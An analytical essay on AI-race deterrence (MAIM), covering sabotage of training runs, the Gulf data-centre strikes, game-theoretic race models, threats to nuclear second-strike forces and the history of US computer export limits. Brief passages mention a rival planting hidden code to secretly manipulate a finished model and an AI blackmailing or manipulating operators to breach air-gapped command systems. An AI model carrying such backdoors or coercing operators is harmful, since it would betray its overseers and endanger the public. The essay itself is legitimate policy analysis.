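Abecassis assesses MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, and a rival must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The rival also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the state facing the threat must take harms and gains into account when it decides what to do. The essay appears in a MIRI series, which makes clear that the views are his own. He considers the red line the main weakness, but also doubts that a saboteur could do more than slow a project.

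Developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would probably notice if a rival corrupted the run. They could then resume training from the last good saved copy. They would lose the work done since that copy was made, perhaps hours of it if they discovered the problem at once and weeks if they did not.

A hidden flaw could do more lasting damage. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code that would let it secretly manipulate the finished model, or claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, where a decisive advantage would matter most. A false claim would be very easy to make, and disproving it could require a long audit or even a new training run. Repeated false claims would become less effective, though, especially if audits kept finding nothing.

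Destroying hardware remotely is difficult. Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach, according to Abecassis. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a training cluster, a three-month run would take about 11 days longer, plus the time needed to find and remove the malicious code. The damage could also be limited because chips can differ between data centres and belong to different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed the attack. The comparison with Stuxnet is only a rough guide, since AI chips depend on shared power and cooling, and a failure in either could stop far more than 11 percent of them.

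Abecassis has also seen sabotage in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, which simulate competition between governments. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had not yet encountered a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt development, but acknowledged that the sample was limited. The evidence is weaker still because the organizers or players decide how much damage each attack does. The exercises are better evidence that players keep racing when sabotage only slows their projects.

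Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also point out that a state can recover by rebuilding a destroyed data centre or moving training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a blockade of chip supplies possible. This would make lost chips much harder to replace but leave the project's existing chips running, so it would work best combined with attacks that destroyed many of them.

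### Damaged data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence on physical attacks comes from the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that scale.

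AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long repairs would take. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company initially warned of a "prolonged" recovery. After further strikes, AWS expected repairs to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that fires had added to the blast damage, fire suppression systems had flooded equipment, and cooling systems had failed. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore services and data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) adds that the company's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

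The buildings faced a delay of more than six months, but most customers were working again much sooner. After the first damage in March, AWS advised its Bahrain customers to move, and most did before another strike in April took down the whole network there, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

The difference would determine whether sabotage could halt an AI project. Suppose a rival attacks every three months and succeeds half the time. If the developer has to repair the site and each successful attack delays the project by six months, r equals 1 and the project stops advancing. If the developer can move the work elsewhere in a month, a 12-month project takes about 14 and a half months. A bank's database can run in almost any data centre, but a frontier training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, and few other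 sites may have that many to spare. The longer delay is therefore more plausible for training, at least while few such sites exist.

The AWS figures may overstate even that delay. Repair crews faced the possibility of renewed fighting, chips were in short supply, and AWS could serve its customers from other countries. A government that believed its survival depended on a project would probably spend whatever it took to reopen the site. Iran's strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war and hit smaller countries that had no nuclear weapons. The strikes don't show that China would attack a data centre in Texas, or the United States one in Inner Mongolia, to stop an AI project.

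The Straits Times reports that the UAE is reacting by revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. Four people familiar with the project expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Construction of the first phase was due to continue with some extra protection. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

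Iran wasn't trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, so this is not a direct test of MAIM. Still, the UAE responded to attacks and threats by protecting its AI project, which states would ideally agree not to do under MAIM. If the UAE divided the campus into ten equal sites, a strike that destroyed one would remove only a tenth of the computing power. Spreading a single training run over several sites would probably slow it down, because the chips have to exchange so much data. Running thousands of copies of a finished model needs much less communication between sites, so the automated research that MAIM is supposed to deter would be partly suited to dispersal.

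A comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, written in defence of MAIM, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power centralised even when they no longer need to. Their companies would then also remain exposed to ordinary wars, which is harder to ask of them since the Gulf strikes. Some RAND researchers recommend the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict, drawing on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

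McNamara's reason for welcoming Soviet missiles that were harder to destroy applies to AI if no lead would be decisive, because each side could then absorb a setback and continue. But if one project could produce a strategic monopoly, its rival would fear that project's resilience most.

### Who did it, and what happens next

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and conclude that AI sabotage lacks four of them, including attribution, and may lack the rest. They expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, so a victim might never learn who had attacked it.

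Hendrycks and Khoja reply that denial works even if nobody can trace the attack, but this does not address the danger that the victim will blame the wrong country. If Russia sabotaged an American project, for example, China would be the obvious suspect. A government that had lost a project worth tens of billions of dollars would be under pressure to retaliate against somebody.

Both sides of the debate about escalation cite American threats of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and conclude that China might be too afraid of retaliation to sabotage an American project. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that such warnings protect the power grid, similar warnings could protect data centres. An attacker that kept to less provocative measures to reduce the risk of retaliation might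 cause only short delays.

Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks and cut cables, through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from such explosions could set AI development back by years. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the measures near the end of the list. Even a conventional missile could cause a nuclear crisis, because the United States might be unable to tell that a long-range Chinese missile wasn't carrying a nuclear warhead.

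Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Their argument is fair when a state really is making such a bid, but it does not apply to a state wrongly accused of one, and two in three alarms were false in the example above.

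They also say that the danger of early attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a good case, since frightened governments might attack even if no one had named the policy. MAIM could make such attacks less reckless by establishing milder options and opening channels for negotiation. It could also make them more likely by encouraging governments to prepare for sabotage and regard it as normal. No country has tried the policy, so neither effect has been measured.

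Wildeford and Delaney see today's norms as another obstacle, because governments treat AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The Gulf strikes give this reply some support, since a state has now openly attacked commercial data centres, but a peacetime attack on a nuclear power would still be a much larger step.

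Abecassis argues in MAIM's favour that leaders are often averse to risk. They may abandon an expensive project that would probably fail, even if the possible gain is large enough to justify continuing in a simple cost-benefit comparison. Sabotage might therefore deter a cautious government even if it could not guarantee a halt. It would be less useful against a government that believed its rival was about to win, because stopping would also seem risky.

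### Does a saboteur need the better AI?

A country that relies on cyberattacks may come to need AI nearly as good as its rival's. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack more than four times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. A country can also use such a model to search its own data centres for weaknesses and intruders. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-driven progress in surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If better defences cut the success rate of attacks in the main example from 50 to 25 percent, the 12-month project would take 19 months instead of 48.

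A weaker country would still have ways to attack. Stuxnet's creators did not have today's AI, and an attacker can bribe an employee or exploit one forgotten machine, while the defenders have to protect everything. A follower could also break in before the leader's defences improved and hide its access until it was needed. But the leader's next model might find the intrusion, and the follower would not know it had lost access until it tried to use it.

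Theft has a similar weakness. According to the comment in defence of MAIM, stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because the threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, which theft narrows. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Better AI could make such thefts easier or harder, and Delaney notes that a country with fewer chips might be unable to keep up even with the stolen model.

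Physical attacks depend much less on AI. Iran, which had no frontier model, put data centres belonging to one of the world's largest technology companies out of action for months. A country could keep this ability while falling further behind in AI, unless AI produces far better defences against missiles and drones. It would need enough weapons to reach the sites that mattered. A planner could estimate that number much as McNamara estimated warheads, although the number of sites might keep growing.

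Cyber sabotage is therefore at least partly a relative measure, and it is likely to fail when the follower most needs it. While the follower is only slightly behind, it has little reason to attack. Once automated research has put the leader far ahead, the leader may have models that can keep the follower's hackers out. The follower would then have to choose between accepting the leader's advantage and firing missiles at a nuclear power.

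## Whether any level is enough when rivals care about being ahead

A country that is secure once its own AI reaches a certain level can let a rival go further. But if its security depends on being ahead, or at least on not falling behind, no level is enough, because the rival can always go beyond it.

### A game with two kinds of payoff

Suppose two countries have reached the level of AI they need for defence, and each has to choose whether to stop or continue. Security at that level is worth 10 points, and continuing takes 2 points' worth of money and effort. The table gives one country's payoff under three assumptions. In the "level" column, AI beyond the required level adds nothing. In the "lead" column, a country that continues alone gains 6 points from being ahead, and its rival loses 6. The last column adds a 5 percent chance that continuing causes a catastrophe in which each country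 loses 100 points, an expected loss of 5. The risk is the same whether one country continues or both do.

| Outcome | Level | Lead | Lead with shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It continues, its rival stops | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| It stops, its rival continues | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Both continue | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, stopping is worth 2 points more than continuing if only the level matters, but continuing is worth 4 points more than stopping if being ahead matters. When being ahead matters, the countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 8 points each, although they could have had 10 each by stopping.

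The shared risk turns the game into a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game. A country now does better to stop if its rival stops (10 points against 9), but to continue if its rival continues (3 against −1). It is stable for both countries to stop or for both to continue, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The larger the prize, the more shared risk it takes before both countries can safely stop. With a prize of 6, the expected loss from catastrophe has to exceed 4 points, and with a prize of 12, it has to exceed 10. A higher risk also means that a country needs less confidence that its rival will stop. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a country should stop only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. At a 10 percent risk, 40 percent is enough. But if a country is certain that its rival will continue, the shared risk gives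 it no reason to stop, because it faces the same danger either way.

### RAND's models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, analyse a similar game. Two identical countries are trying to build AGI, which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will get AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

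(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40, and the cautious country has a 30 percent chance of winning. The left side is then 12. If the shared cost is 5, both countries accelerate. If it is 15, they are in a coordination game and can both keep to the baseline if they trust each other. The result depends on how much better it is to finish first than second. If the benefits of AGI spread so widely that the loser got 80, the left side would fall to 4, and even a cost of 5 would make restraint stable.

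The model doesn't show that countries could stop altogether, because AGI arrives in every case and the baseline is only a slower, safer route to it. It also rests on the questionable assumption that both countries suffer the full harm from acceleration even when the cautious one wins, so a country can't reduce the danger by being careful alone. If the harm occurred only when an accelerating country won, a country in this example would have reason to stay cautious even against a racing rival once the harm exceeded 40.

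Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is then easier to sustain if steady development earns more than acceleration. In the example with a shared cost of 5, they calculate how much more it has to earn when each country is committed to one pace until AGI arrives. The difference is about 0.8 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and 7 if the chance is 50 percent. An agreement would therefore be harder to keep as AGI came to seem closer.

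*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the basic game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds, or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or AI with the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated rounds could help cooperation, so the effect of repetition evidently depends on what else is in the model. More importantly, in both papers a large enough shared danger can make restraint worthwhile.

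### Can a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it can't, however terrible the catastrophe. In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the country gains its full value, V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. The other country gets little or nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers the same loss if it isn't. If it gets nothing, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so when

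π × V > I

The loss D appears in both countries' payoffs, so it cancels out. But deployment is worth doing in its own right only when

π × V > I + (1 − π) × D

Tan's "suicide region" lies between these two conditions. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 200, each country would rather deploy than be beaten once the prize exceeds 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 62.5. For any prize in between, both countries race to deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. If the loss were 2,000, the second threshold would rise to 512.5, while the first would remain 12.5.

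Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that decides not to launch a first strike avoids retaliation, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. Holding back in the AGI race offers no such protection. The problem is worse if each country thinks it is more careful than the other. With the same numbers, a country that put its own chance of safe AGI at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent would want to deploy first whatever the size of the prize, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make it hurry more.

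This explains well why a country might race despite being afraid, but it assumes that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't. In the numerical game at the start of this section, the shared loss also cancels out when the rival continues, but not when it stops. Tan's result is therefore a stronger objection to stopping alone than to a mutual agreement that each side can verify.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the countries split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan suggests a treaty that shares the profits from AGI. Profits are relatively easy to share, but a country that feared military domination would also want a share of the military power, which the winner would be much less willing to give up.

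### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, trying to win is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. An AI capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which might end its democracy.

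Katzke and Futerman give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Since racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint, this is a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

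The payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on giving the winner 2 points. If the winner got 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's example shows why a government might place a higher value on winning. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considered Chinese domination as bad as human extinction would go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk.

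Governments might behave differently if they thought extinction was worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, a country pauses even when its rival continues. If it is less severe, pausing may depend on mutual trust, or both countries may race. The leader may also pause while the follower tries to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

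In this model, the pressure to race is greatest when the countries are nearly level, since each then has a good chance of winning by cutting corners. This is a problem for arms control, because rivals would probably find equal limits easiest to accept. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a pause more likely. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. They rely heavily on open letters and opinion polls, which provide little evidence of how leaders in Beijing or Washington weigh extinction against defeat.

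The disagreement is therefore more about the payoffs than about game theory. Katzke and Futerman are right that a prisoner's dilemma is not inevitable, but they have not shown that governments see victory as nearly worthless. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, and American leaders believe it, trust is still possible.

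### Planning for the worst

Trust is hard to maintain when a rival's progress is hidden. Rendall and colleagues point out that because AI is so hard to count and test, two governments could disagree about which of them was stronger. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security experts, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. In the past, such work needed many people and large investments, which made it easier for rivals to notice.

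A planner who can't rule out hidden progress by a rival has reason to prepare for the worst plausible case, since too little preparation could be fatal and too much only wastes money. But the rival sees the preparations and may respond with its own. Suppose each country needs 100 units of AI capability for defence, plus some further amount for every unit it thinks its rival has. The next table shows where the countries' requirements settle if each knows the other's actual capability, and if each adds 25 percent to its estimate of the other to be safe.

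| Extra units needed per unit of rival capability | Requirement with accurate estimates | Requirement with a 25 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 500 | No limit |

If a country adds a safety margin to plan for the worst, it needs more AI, but the amount stays finite as long as it depends little on what its rival has. If it depends heavily on the rival, the same margin means that no level is enough. A country that only wants to match its rival is even more vulnerable to this. Two such countries could stop at any equal level if their estimates were accurate, but with a margin of 25 percent, one country's 100 units would lead the other to build 125, the first would respond with about 156, and so on without end.

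A figure of 25 percent looks optimistic for AI. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's help, METR's highest estimate of the model's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest. A government assessing a rival's secret model would have far less information.

The pace of change also affects how cautious a planner has to be. Pruet and colleagues think a government that expects to have time to respond to a rival's advance is less likely to strike first. The government can wait for evidence before it spends more if AI improves gradually, but waiting is much riskier if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure to deploy, as long as it shows that the rival is far behind. News that the rival was close could increase that pressure. Roussel and colleagues describe an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much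 about a competitor's progress makes disaster more likely, because the competitors spend less on safety.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether moving faster would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage in effect argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Brundage has the better case unless governments can make the race transparent, and a racing government has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

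### Enough AI to protect nuclear retaliation

Worst-case planning would matter much less if falling behind in AI were less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman recognise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. If it can't, a nuclear power plausibly has enough AI for its survival once it can protect its second-strike force, and the systems that command that force, from its rivals.

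In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear retaliation will survive. Invading a country remains dangerous as long as it can retaliate against even a few of the invader's cities. Swarms of AI-controlled drones would not change that, even if the defender had no AGI. That defender could also resist blackmail over its most vital interests. Fearon therefore sees no reason to panic about which country gets AGI first.

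This would reduce the difference between winning and losing the race. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 5, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once the difference falls from 60 to below 25. Like assured destruction, the standard doesn't require a country to match its rival, and both countries can meet it at once. The idea may be familiar in Beijing. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on both sides remaining vulnerable.

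#### Finding submarines

The United States, Britain, France and Russia rely on nuclear missile submarines being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. The science would then be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of the service life of the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines, which would not yet have made its first deployment.

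One way AI might make submarines easier to find is by helping to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconductors can be used to detect the faint magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull, and ones that work at higher temperatures would make large networks of sensors more practical. However, Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough, and say scientists disagree deeply about how much AI will speed up their work. Faster research could also help designers make submarines quieter or build better decoys.

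Even with much better sensors, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at about the same time. Fearon emphasises that an enormous number of things would have to go right in an operation nobody could fully test beforehand. He draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so much incomplete information from different sensors may be beyond any computer. Fearon adds that AI can't predict a choice made by tossing a coin in private. A submarine commander could choose a route that way to keep an enemy from predicting it, but this wouldn't help if sensors could detect the submarine wherever it went.

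#### Stopping missiles and breaking into command systems

AI might also help a country build a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived its first strike. Fearon doubts that a perfect defence is physically possible, and such a complex system would be impossible to test at full scale. He also points out that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive on missiles. A country that lost confidence in its missiles might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and leave them there. This supports his argument that retaliation would be hard to prevent, but the devices could be stolen or set off by accident, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to deter.

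Cyberattacks are a more direct threat to command systems. Even if a government isolates these systems behind an air gap, an AI might get in by manipulating or blackmailing their operators. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could do this reliably, but observes that a country might then have at least five bigger problems than nuclear weapons. A less extreme danger is that a government comes to doubt its own systems, because an air gap can't rule out malicious code planted before the equipment was installed.

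Together, these arguments make a completely disarming attack look unlikely in the near future, though they are less reliable for predicting what a superintelligence might do. They may also not calm a frightened government, since stability depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection.

#### How the required level moves

The minimum arsenal a country needs for secure retaliation depends on its rival's capabilities. Suppose a country wants 100 warheads to reach their targets. If half its warheads would survive a first strike and all of those would get through, it needs 200. If the rival's submarine tracking improved and only 10 percent would survive, it would need 1,000. If the rival's missile defences also stopped half of the surviving warheads, it would need 2,000.

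The country could instead use AI to protect the weapons it already has, by searching its command software for flaws or testing whether the latest sensors can find its submarines. If its rival built a better model for attacks, the country would need better protection, but it would not have to match the rival in every use of AI. The amount of AI it needs would therefore depend less on the rival's total capability, as in the upper rows of the planning table, where the requirement stays finite even if planners are cautious.

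A country that fell too far behind could also make up for weaker AI with more warheads, decoys and new ways of delivering them. The limit on AI would then lead to a nuclear arms race, which Fearon acknowledges would be expensive and could create new dangers. Weaker states losing ground might also be tempted to automate their launch decisions, Rendall and colleagues warn. This would be cheap but reckless, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for it.

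A government could use the criterion of secure retaliation to judge when it had enough AI to survive a confrontation with another nuclear power, but it might still want more for other purposes, such as fighting a limited conventional war or keeping its economy competitive. The criterion is no help to a country without nuclear weapons, unless an ally protects it. Fearon himself worries more about AI helping terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and a second-strike force is of little use against groups that have no cities to retaliate against.

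### Where more stops mattering

The third test for a measure of AI is whether there is a level beyond which having more stops mattering. Secure retaliation gives that test a definite purpose, but some of the four candidate measures meet it better than others.

Training compute is a poor measure of how much AI is enough. No number of operations or chips marks the point at which a country's deterrent becomes secure, because that depends on its submarines, its command systems and the attacks its rival can mount. The AI needed to protect the deterrent might also use only a small part of the country's chips. The country's total compute would then keep rising for commercial reasons long after it had enough for its military need.

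Evaluated capability is more promising if the test concerns a specific defensive job. A nuclear command system is a limited set of machines and software that its owner can keep small and rarely change. It therefore has a limited number of flaws to find, much as the Soviet Union had a limited number of cities to target. A model that could find every flaw an attacker might use would be good enough for that job, and a better one would add little. But it would be hard to know when the model had found them all, since a rival's next model might find one it missed. The pass mark would therefore have to be success against the best available attacker rather than a fixed score.

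How much AI is enough depends on whether a state is leading or following. A follower with a secure deterrent might accept being years behind in most uses of AI, provided that it kept up in the few that threatened its submarines and command systems. Closing the rest of the gap would add little to its chances of survival. But a leader that hoped a larger advantage would eventually defeat the follower's deterrent would have no reason to stop extending its lead unless it came to accept that the follower would always be able to retaliate.

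A state that wants only to prevent a rival's bid for domination needs a limited capacity for sabotage, because it has to stop the project only once. With a secure deterrent it would need even less, since a rival's superintelligence would no longer threaten its survival and it would have less reason to risk a war to prevent it. This limit disappears if states also sabotage each other for ordinary advantage. In Root's basic game, both countries choose sabotage before any wonder weapon is added to the model. A state that behaved this way would want the means to attack every important project its rival started.

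## Revisable limits, limits on pace, and warning without limits

Governments that cannot name a level of AI that will always be enough could instead set a limit and revise it as technology changes, slow progress without choosing where it should stop, or warn each other about large projects without restricting them. Revision has the longest record of the three. From 1993 to 2006, the United States repeatedly changed a limit on the computers its companies could sell abroad.

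### Export limits on computers

The US government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and a company needed a licence to sell a machine above a set speed to certain countries. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but did not measure how well a machine would do a particular job.

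In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by how concerned it was about each one. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the fastest computers that companies could sell to tier 3 without a licence.

| Date announced or in force | Limit for tier 3 |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
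| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised them nearly a thousandfold, with most of the changes in the last two years of that period. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration gave "continuing technological advancement" as the reason for the August 2000 change in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put the next increase into force.

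By May 1999 engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 2000 limit for tier 3. Because each machine was slow enough to sell without a licence, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective. A developer who trained an AI model across many small, unmonitored groups of chips would exploit the same gap in the MIRI draft.

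Officials disagreed about how much the clusters mattered. In 2002 the State Department thought clusters had made fast computers impossible to control effectively. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

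### A limit that followed the market

To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the White House told Congress that servers of about that speed would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies on the White House's list and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. The forecast was too early, though it may have been right about the direction of the market. It came from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study of its own.

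Defense officials told the auditors that the government had based the limit on the market and on its ability to enforce the limit, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. An Energy Department agency had judged that even machines of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The government raised the limit to 19 times that level because it thought it could no longer enforce a lower one.

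This is a bad sign for AI limits. McNamara based his number on an estimate of what the United States needed for its security, whereas the export limit came to depend on what companies were about to sell. The export limit rose, but a limit on training compute would have to fall as methods improved, and each reduction would forbid something companies had been doing legally. The computer industry lobbied for the increases, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to lobby against reductions.

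### Changing the unit

Presidents could raise the limit within months, but replacing MTOPS, the unit it was measured in, took years. By December 2000 government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote in July 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law. The replacement arrived in April 2006.

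The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes problems with the old formula. It counted the many short calculations that cheap processors had become able to do for sound and video, which could overstate a computer's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate mass-market systems from vector supercomputers, specialised machines with more value for national security.

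The new formula counts only high-precision operations and gives them different weights:

weighted speed = 0.9 × speed of a vector computer, or 0.3 × speed of any other computer

A limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion actual operations on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on an ordinary one. The government had also considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and of the connections between chips. It found that every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

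An AI agreement could face the same problem. Training compute might become a poor guide if developers shifted computation from training to running the finished model. The parties would then need a new unit, not just a lower limit, and each government would probably prefer the unit that made its own systems look less restricted.

### Who would revise an AI limit, and how fast?

The 2006 change also required agreement among the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that coordinates export controls. The members discussed the new limit in April 2005 and agreed to it in December. The president reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect in April. The process took a year, which was quick for so many governments, but it followed several years of study. In 2002 the United States had allowed sales of computers up to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other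 members. Their limit stayed at 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage.

The European Union has a faster procedure. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This flexibility reduces the harm from a threshold that is slightly out of date.

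The next table shows how much a compute limit would loosen during delays of these lengths if algorithmic progress made training three or ten times as efficient each year.

| Delay | Example | Threefold progress | Tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest EU objection period | 1.3 times looser | 1.8 times looser |
| 6 months | Longest EU objection period | 1.7 times looser | 3.2 times looser |
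| 12 months | Wassenaar discussion to US rule | 3 times looser | 10 times looser |

At the threefold rate, the limit would become about 350 times looser if revising it took as long as replacing MTOPS did after the auditors criticized it.

The EU's speed would be hard to reproduce between rivals, because nobody has the kind of authority over the United States and China that the Commission has over every company that sells AI in the EU. If the technical body in the MIRI draft proposed a lower limit, either government could veto it. A country that had just found a more efficient training method would have good reason to, since the old limit would let it build better models than its rival could.

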